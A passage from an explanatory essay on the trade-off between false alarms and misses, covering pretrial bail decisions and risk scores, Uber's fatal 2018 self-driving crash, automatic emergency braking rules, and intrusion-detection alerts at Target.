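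The captain's position also differs because he has accepted a duty to protect particular people. Someone who believes in the doctrine can still condemn a guard who sleeps through a burglary, since the guard has broken a promise as well as allowed a harm. The captain's duty likewise makes a miss more blameworthy, but it doesn't weaken the claim of the people in the other aircraft, who never agreed to bear the risk of his mistakes.

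## Bail decisions and the errors that leave no record

A judge who jails a harmless person before trial will probably never hear about the mistake, whereas the crew of a warship that shoots down an airliner will hear about theirs within hours.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail, or in some places order detention outright. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. *The Heavy Costs of High Bail* (Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman, 2016) reported that roughly 450,000 people were awaiting trial in American jails on any given day, typically because they had not posted bail.

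In a bail decision, the threat is that the defendant will skip court or commit a crime before trial. Releasing someone who does either is a miss, even though releasing is an act, and jailing someone who would have done neither is a false alarm. After a bad miss, reporters can look up who signed the release, and many American judges face elections. *Fixing Bail* (Wiseman, 2017) attributes the overuse of jail partly to judges' skewed incentives. Statutes often tell judges to detain defendants only when nothing else will protect the public or prevent flight, but Wiseman thinks judges still jail too many people. The separation of powers usually stops legislatures from cutting judges' pay or dismissing them, so he proposes that legislatures limit judges' discretion with mandatory bail guidelines based on statistical estimates of each defendant's risk.

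### What a court can observe

A defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing or rob a shop, so the court does not find out whether he would have done either if released. It finds out only how the defendants it released behaved.

| | The defendant would have stayed out of trouble | The defendant would have fled or offended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | Correct release: visible | Miss: visible |
| Judge detains | False positive: invisible | Correct detention: invisible |

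Judges get one-sided feedback because they learn how a defendant would behave on release only if they release the defendant. When they detain someone, they cannot show whether the detention was a mistake or prevented a crime.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released skip court or commit a crime. The court's records can't show how many of the 200 jailed defendants would have done the same. If 150 would have, the judge caught 56% of the threats and jailed only 7% of the harmless defendants. If only 20 would have, the judge caught 14% of the threats and jailed 21% of the harmless defendants, which is worse than jailing 200 defendants at random.

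Judges discover only some of their mistakes through experience. A judge who trusts homeless defendants too much will soon find out, when some of those released fail to return to court. But if a judge wrongly believes that homeless defendants always flee, and jails them all, none will have the chance to return and show that the belief is wrong.

Penalties cannot easily correct the imbalance between false positives and misses. If nobody can discover a false positive, the judge's expected penalty for it is zero, however harsh the official penalty. Any penalty for misses then pushes the judge towards jailing defendants.

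### Learning from the people judges released

A computer model trained on court records has the same gap. It learns from the recorded outcomes of past cases, called labels, and only released defendants have one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate this selective labels problem, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can record. With money bail, a defendant's savings also affect whether their outcome is recorded.

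The gap would matter less if judges released people at random. Suppose 100 defendants have identical paper records, but 50 of them have a relative in court who promises to bring them back. The judge releases those 50, and 5 fail to appear. Of the 50 who are detained, 20 would have failed to appear if released. A model trained on the records of the released defendants would estimate a 10% failure rate, so a court that relied on it to release all 100 would expect 10 failures and get 25.

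Missing outcomes can make a model too lenient. For defendants whom judges always jail, the model has no outcomes to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections for missing data require every case to have some chance of receiving a label, whereas some defendants may be ineligible for bail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one proposed remedy, which is to assume a bad outcome wherever many decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This is sensible if they agree because they know something about the defendants, but if they all reject a case for fear of bad publicity, the model will wrongly treat that fear as evidence about the defendants.

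### Lenient judges and strict judges

The best evidence about what jailed defendants would have done if released, short of releasing some at random, comes from differences between judges. Where courts assign cases more or less by chance, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this variation to study about 750,000 release decisions that followed arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges there to consider only the risk of flight, so "crime" in the study's main results means failing to appear in court.

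Their method of comparison, called contraction, can be illustrated with invented numbers. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. A strict judge releases 80, and 15 fail to appear. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes the court recorded, and let an algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to jail. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18 who failed to appear, the algorithm would have released 80 people with 12 failures, three fewer than the strict judge, who jailed the same number. Nobody has to guess what the lenient judge's detainees would have done. The strict judge's result also includes the full benefit of any private impression of a defendant that proved correct.

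Kleinberg and his colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges. The algorithm would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records.

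Both gains come from separating risky defendants from harmless ones more accurately, that is, from a higher d′. They do not show whether New York's judges jailed too many people or too few. A court could use the better predictions to reduce misses, false positives or both. A judge who is held accountable only for misses has a strong incentive to choose the 24.7% gain and keep as many people in jail as before.

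### What judges did with risk scores

Many courts already give judges a risk score, and judges often ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system turned each defendant's age, criminal record and current charges into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of the total.

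The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, that comes to about 3,300 lenient overrides and 3,800 harsh ones. Overall, 83% of defendants went free before trial, and the algorithm would have released 84%. The judges therefore jailed about as many people as the algorithm recommended, but many of those they jailed were people it would have released.

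Angelova and her colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, while the other 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number.

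These estimates rely on a version of the same comparison between judges. To estimate how everyone below a given risk score would behave if released, the researchers compared the judges' release rates for that group with the misconduct that followed, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Without the near-random assignment of cases, the records would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm, depending on assumptions about the people in jail.

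The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. In a survey, the stronger judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. They also set money bail less often and relied more on supervision or treatment. In this city, then, poor use of information did more visible damage than an unusually strict threshold, although the data cannot show that the algorithm's own threshold was right. However, the officers who prepared the risk reports recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain.

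Judges elsewhere have departed from the scores in different directions. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Those who departed from the recommendations often penalised a defendant's criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the instrument did. In Wisconsin, the score was harsher than the judge. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what it describes as the first randomised field trial of such scores, in which a judge there saw the score in some cases but not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that in about a fifth of the cases decided without the score, the judge asked only for a signed promise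 where the instrument would have recommended cash bail. Giving the judge the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. Adopting a risk score may therefore increase or reduce the number of people a court jails, depending on how strict its judges already were and where the designer set the threshold.

### After a violent arrest and before an election

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after a highly visible miss, even though another judge had generally made the release decision. Angelova and her colleagues studied what happened after a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been free before trial and now faced a charge of homicide or another very serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants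 and less than 1 point for white defendants, and it was concentrated among people whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

Angelova and her colleagues explain this as an overreaction to a vivid memory. Judges' fear of being in the news next would produce the same pattern, and the data don't show which explanation is right. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed, which suggests that the extra detentions did little good, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real benefit.

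Elections provide better evidence about sanctions, because an approaching vote makes a miss more damaging to a judge without changing the defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed.

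A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) explains that decisions in the Kentucky research changed even where the predictions of risk stayed the same. The recommendation therefore gave the judges no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could point to the official advice if the defendant offended. Another possibility is that judges took the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

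This protection did not keep Kentucky's judges following the state's risk assessments for long. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the assessments' initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Judges were also more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black.

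### Aims and crimes missing from the data

Judges may care about things that an algorithm does not predict. A judge who worries mainly about violence might release a defendant who will probably miss court and jail another who might hurt somebody. That judge would score worse in a study that counts all misconduct alike, because of different priorities. Kleinberg and his colleagues reply that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and racial disparities as well. Angelova and her colleagues repeated their analysis with only missed court dates, only new crimes and only violent crimes, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 91%.

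Researchers also disagree about what makes a detention harmful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* distinguishes two ways of counting the harm. The first assigns one weight to every detention and another to every crime or missed hearing, then adds them up. A court can do this for its current policy without knowing what detainees would have done if released, but it must estimate that to predict the effect of releasing more of them. The second considers what each person would have done if released, and counts jailing a harmless defendant as a particular wrong to that person. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a false positive, but it depends entirely on outcomes that nobody can observe.

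Judges may also know things that the records leave out. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates which ignore such information may be badly biased. This is a serious problem for simulations that fill in missing outcomes from similar-looking defendants, and a smaller one for comparisons between judges with similar caseloads. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had less unrecorded information to draw on, because they generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that the researchers obtained. The hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and a prosecutor almost never attended.

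In a study of New York City reported by Courthouse News, Ashesh Rambachan estimated more cautiously that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum and concerns another city, so it does not contradict the figure of 90%, but it is a safer basis for saying that many judges misjudge risk.

Recent work has not settled how well researchers can estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with a risk score and the score alone. The researchers had all the information the judges had, so facts known only to the judges are less likely to have biased the results. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues, however, that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions. That is true, but the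 amount of guesswork varies with the defendant's risk. In the mid-Atlantic city, at least one judge usually released everybody with a low risk score, so the researchers there had to guess little about those defendants. They had to guess much more about the high-risk defendants, whom most judges jailed.

Re-arrest is an imperfect measure of crime. Police never solve some crimes, they arrest some innocent people, and they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. The results for missed court dates partly avoid this problem, because a missed date does not depend on where the police patrol. But a defendant who misses a date has not always fled, and may have confused the date or had no way to get to court.

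Counting misconduct only until the case ends also makes jail look safer than it is. Gupta and colleagues used the chance assignment of judges in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh to estimate that money bail increased the likelihood of conviction by 12% and reoffending by 6% to 9%. Some of the crime that a judge prevents by setting bail may therefore be offset by later crime that nobody is likely to trace to that decision.

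## Uber's self-driving car and the delay built in to avoid false alarms

Anyone riding in a self-driving car notices a false alarm when it brakes hard on an empty road, whereas a judge never learns which of the people in jail would have behaved well. Misses are harder to notice, because software that fails to react to a pedestrian may do no harm for years if the pedestrian stops or the person behind the wheel takes over. Neither happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night.

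Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

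| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects her. The software classifies her as "other", an unknown object, and assumes that she is standing still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and other. The predicted path switches between standing still and driving along the next lane. |
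| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, first standing still and then travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | 44 | She is "other" again and partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43 | She is a bicycle again and fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible. The software holds back the brakes for one second. |
| 0.2 | 40 | The second ends. The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
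| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turns the wheel. She brakes 0.7 seconds after the impact. |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady walk across the road. It also never treated pedestrians outside a crosswalk as intending to cross. Uber knew that people jaywalk, because it trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers.

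### One second without brakes

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied only in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. During the second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because the software might make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

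Waiting for a second look is a sensible way to reduce false alarms when there is time, as there was for conventional air-defence radar crews. But a car at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in a second, and Uber's delay applied only when the car already had little room left. The software had been tracking Herzberg for more than four seconds. If it had kept her earlier positions, it would have had much less need for another second of evidence.

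After the delay, the car braked as hard as the software's limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

These two rules worked badly together. An emergency already required harder braking than the software allowed, and after a one-second wait the car would need to brake even harder. Unless the obstacle moved or the software found a way around it, the crash would count as unavoidable and the car would not brake hard.

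Hard braking could have made a large difference even 1.2 seconds before the impact. The recorded speeds imply the car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking at 0.71 g over that distance would have reduced its speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17 mph. Braking at 0.92 g, the average police measured in tests on that road, would have been just enough to stop the car. Both estimates assume the brakes reach full force immediately, but Uber's software limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph.

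The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, since false alarms are normal in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable. Concern about false alarms gives some support to that rule too, because a hazard that looks unavoidable may not exist. But by then the software had checked for a full second, so a false alarm was less likely than before.

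### Rear-end crashes and uncomfortable passengers

Developers have good reason to avoid needless braking, which is unpleasant for passengers and risks a collision with the car behind. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that more cautious software gives a safer ride but more often slams on the brakes unnecessarily. It also cites two anonymous sources at Uber, who told The Information that the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. If they were right, Uber had both raised the threshold for braking and delayed it, though the NTSB's account describes only the delay and the limits on braking.

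Uber's crash records would have drawn its engineers' attention to false positives. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Other vehicles hit the test cars in 33 of these, including 25 rear-end crashes. The test cars hit something only twice, a bent post and a parked car. The records do not show how many of the rear-end crashes followed needless braking, but engineers who tuned the software to prevent the crashes they had seen would have made it brake less.

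A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If the true risk of killing a pedestrian had been one in 17,000 trips, the cars would still have had about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 trips without a death.

Better tracking would have made hard braking unnecessary. Uber later ran the crash data through newer software, which kept each object's history and allowed for jaywalkers. It recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. A car can stop from 44 mph in that distance at an average of about 0.22 g, less than a third of the old braking limit. Like the radio warning that the Stark's operator offered to send, such braking would do little harm if it proved unnecessary.

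### The factory brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could recognise pedestrians and cyclists, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The preliminary crash report stated that emergency braking was unavailable under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", as KQED reported in May 2018. The final report gives different reasons for switching off the Volvo's system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands from the two computers.

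Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with slightly different walking speeds and angles. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

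Before the crash, Uber had switched the system off because of an engineering conflict and had not fully replaced the protection it provided. Uber may have seen no choice, but when it resumed testing nine months after the crash, its radars were using a different frequency, and it had worked out with Volvo which system should control the brakes.

### An operator with a phone

Uber was relying on Vasquez to make up for the software's limitations. It had instructed her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds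 to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

The software did not alert Vasquez when it began to withhold braking. She was supposed to recognise the emergency herself and brake, even though the computer had already detected it. A Patriot crew in Iraq, by contrast, saw the computer's classification of a target before deciding whether to fire.

People are also poor at watching for rare failures in a machine, and they tend to get worse as the machine gets more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn before the crash, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly so it could run more test cars.

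Uber punished phone use severely but seldom checked for it. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Nobody had reported Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in late 2017. If supervisors had checked more often, they could have discovered her phone habit before the fatal crash.

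### The operator's plea and the company's changes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with their inattention as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the board recognised that repeated, uneventful trips inevitably make an operator less vigilant, but still named Vasquez as the cause and Uber only as a contributor. The board does not assign legal blame, although readers may easily take "probable cause" to mean legal blame.

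In March 2019 the prosecutor in Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. The prosecutor had taken over the case because of a conflict of interest in the county where the crash happened. But Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

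There is a reasonable case for punishing her, because she broke a rule meant to protect people outside the car. But she had no control over the delay, the braking limits or the decision to switch off the Volvo's system. Her punishment encourages other operators to watch the road but gives designers little reason to change such settings.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later, and it closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed action suppression, enabled hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.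 Uber had also created a safety department separate from the development team.

Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. This suggests the delay had sacrificed safety for little benefit, but the evidence is limited. Its cars were driving much more slowly, so the software had more time to check each hazard. Uber had also improved the software's object tracking, which could have reduced false alarms enough to offset any increase from removing the delay.

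### Braking at nothing

Owners of ordinary cars with automatic braking complain about the opposite error, which they call phantom braking: the car brakes sharply with nothing in the way. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. The same month it began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas, and in 2024 it widened that inquiry to roughly 3 million. Tesla had already recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 because a software update could trigger false collision warnings or unexpected braking.

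Tesla drivers filed fewer than one complaint for every thousand cars, but most drivers probably don't report needless braking to a federal agency, so the complaint rate doesn't measure how often it happened. The complaints do show that drivers notice false positives and blame the car for them.

A miss is easier to blame on the driver. In an ordinary car, the driver is supposed to brake, and automatic braking is a backup. If neither brakes, investigators may attribute the crash to inattention and never ask whether the backup should have worked. In the sanction model, the carmaker's misses therefore have low visibility, which gives a carmaker that responds only to complaints a reason to set the braking threshold too high.

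Phantom braking can also lead to misses indirectly, because a driver who no longer trusts automatic braking may switch it off if the car allows this.

### A federal test for each error

In May 2024, NHTSA published FMVSS 127, a safety standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Their systems must brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

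To test for misses, the regulator drives a car towards a dummy vehicle or a dummy pedestrian, and the car must stop without touching it. The vehicle tests go up to 62 mph, and the pedestrian tests take place in daylight and darkness. Two further tests check for false positives. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system fails these tests if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking, so slight needless braking is allowed.

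The two false-positive tests are much weaker than the others. A car can pass both and still brake at shadows, bridges or road signs. A model that braked hard for nothing once every 100,000 miles would almost certainly pass, but a million such cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would make 120,000 needless hard stops annually. Mitsubishi told the regulator that nobody could predict every situation that might cause a false positive, and the regulator considers that the two tests provide only a minimum level of assurance.

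The regulator considered two alternatives. The first would have required manufacturers to keep documents showing that they had followed industry standards for preventing false braking. Volkswagen and the parts maker ZF supported this because they thought false positives are best prevented during development. Other carmakers objected to the paperwork, and safety groups did not want documents to replace tests. The regulator kept the tests and noted that it could still ask for such documents in an investigation.

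The second alternative was to make cars record the details whenever automatic braking reduced their speed by more than about 12 mph. The NTSB and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, supported recording. Volkswagen replied that investigators would usually need camera footage to judge whether braking had been justified, and that most current cars could not store it. This is a real difficulty, because when a car brakes in time there is no crash to prove that the danger was real, and a prevented collision can look the same as phantom braking in speed data alone. The regulator decided against the requirement but left open changing the rules on data recorders later.

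Requiring a car to stop without contact from high speed also makes false positives harder to avoid. At 0.9 g, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 44 metres from 62 mph. At the higher speed, it must therefore decide whether to brake from much farther away, when its sensors have less information and an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. Without better sensors or software, a manufacturer can meet the stricter test only by making the car brake on weaker evidence.

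### The deadline in 2026

Carmakers asked the regulator to reconsider the standard, and it made only small changes in November 2024. John Bozzella, the president of their trade group, complained that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). His group then asked a federal appeals court to review the standard (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025). The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reconsidered the matter.

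On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite its title, the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, so the 2029 deadline still applied in early December. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models found that the cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road.

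Most new cars will have some form of automatic braking whatever happens to the deadline. In December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. That promise covers only low-speed braking, but the regulator found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph. A delay would therefore mainly affect the crashes in which a miss does the most harm. It could still be worthwhile if manufacturers used the time to improve detection at night and at a distance. Without that time, they might build cars that pass the tests by braking too readily.

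The regulator has asked the public and the industry for data on how often cars brake for no reason and how dangerous this is. In 2024 it rejected a recording requirement that could have supplied some of that data.

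## Network security: systems that alert and systems that block

A company that buys security software can often choose how much the software does without human approval, whereas carmakers decide how readily a car brakes by itself. In alert mode, the software alerts an analyst to a possible attack, and the analyst decides what to do. In blocking mode, it cuts a connection, deletes a file or isolates a computer on its own.

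Whether a system alerts or blocks changes how much harm a false positive does. A mistaken alert takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, whereas a mistaken block can stop a shop from taking payments. The same detector may therefore need two thresholds. In the earlier example, a needless isolation counted as one unit of harm and a miss as 50, so the threshold for isolating a computer was a 2% probability of a real threat. If checking an alert counts as a twentieth of a unit, checking is worthwhile from a probability of about 0.1%.

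Alerts also take time to reach someone who can act on them. Suppose that a check costs h and always gives the right answer, but that a real intruder does D units of extra damage while the alert waits. Alerting then has an expected cost of h + P × D, and automatic isolation has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FP. Automatic isolation is the better choice when

P ≥ (C_FP − h) / (C_FP + D)

If the intruder does no damage before someone reads the alert, the software should isolate a computer automatically only when an attack is at least 95% likely. That threshold falls to 9% if the intruder does 10 units of damage in that time, and to 2% if the intruder does all 50. Fast attacks therefore justify automatic blocking on much weaker evidence than slow ones. The formula assumes that somebody reads the alert.

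### One false alarm in 100,000

Naka designed his Arctic radar alarm to give one false alarm a day. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out how good an intrusion detector would have to be to come close to that rate. He imagined an office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers log a million records a day. He supposed that an average intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so he treated the log as 100,000 events a day, and he supposed that two of those events are intrusions.

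A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events produces two true alarms and one false one on a typical day, so each alarm has a 66% chance of being real. If the detector catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, the chance falls to 58%. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion.

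In the bell-curve model, catching 70% of intrusions with one false alarm per 100,000 events requires a d′ of about 4.8. A detector with a d′ of 2 would catch about 1% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best detectors came close to meeting it. Some of these matched activity against signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. Such detectors caught far fewer attacks when the testers used unfamiliar ones. A broader signature can catch more variants, but it will also match more harmless activity, as Patriot's broad missile criteria did.

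These tests are more than 25 years old, and Axelsson chose his base rate by judgement. But the calculation applies to any network where intrusions are a tiny share of events, and he expected the problem to get worse as faster computers logged more activity.

### More alarms than anyone can check

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He thought a security officer would learn to ignore all the alarms, even if there were few enough to check. According to *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system, which security staff call alert fatigue.

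Some alarms go unread because there isn't time to check them. If each of 102 daily alarms takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 25 hours. One person on an eight-hour shift can check 32. If that person picks them at random, about 69% of the intrusions that the software detected will still get through.

A more sensitive detector can stop fewer attacks. Suppose a company lowers its alert threshold so that the detector catches 95% of intrusions instead of 70%. If the extra false alarms cut the share of alerts that staff check from 90% to 30%, the company goes from stopping 63% of intrusions to stopping about 29%.

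The maker of the detector may still prefer the lower threshold. If an attack succeeds without an alert, customers will blame the software, but if there was an alert, they will ask why their own staff ignored it. In the sanction model, each extra alert moves some of the expected penalty for a miss from the designer to the operator, who also does the extra work.

One compromise is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Uber's one-second delay was also a wait for more evidence, but a second was too long in that situation. Network intruders often take days, which can leave more time to wait.

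### Alerts at Target

In November and December 2013, intruders stole details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. They had obtained a password from one of Target's refrigeration contractors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based mainly on press coverage and expert analyses, dates their first entry to 12 November. By 30 November, the intruders had infected most of Target's tills with software that copied card data.

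That day they also installed software to carry the data out of the network, and a FireEye detection product raised an alert. It raised more alerts when the intruders updated their software on 2 and 3 December. Data began to leave on 2 December. Target's executives told Congress they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December.

FireEye's product could delete malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had reportedly turned this function off. The Senate staff took this claim from Bloomberg Businessweek, which cited two people who had audited the product's performance. In a court brief citing sworn testimony, the Financial Institution Plaintiffs (2015), a group of banks and credit unions suing Target, also said that Target had used FireEye only to detect malware and not to block it.

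Turning off automatic deletion was a common choice. Two security experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did so, because the feature sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. The security chief of the aircraft maker Bombardier, which also used FireEye, said in MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) that this was not unusual. The choice was also defensible in this case, because about two days passed between the first FireEye alert and the first export of data, so an analyst who investigated promptly could have kept the card numbers inside the network.

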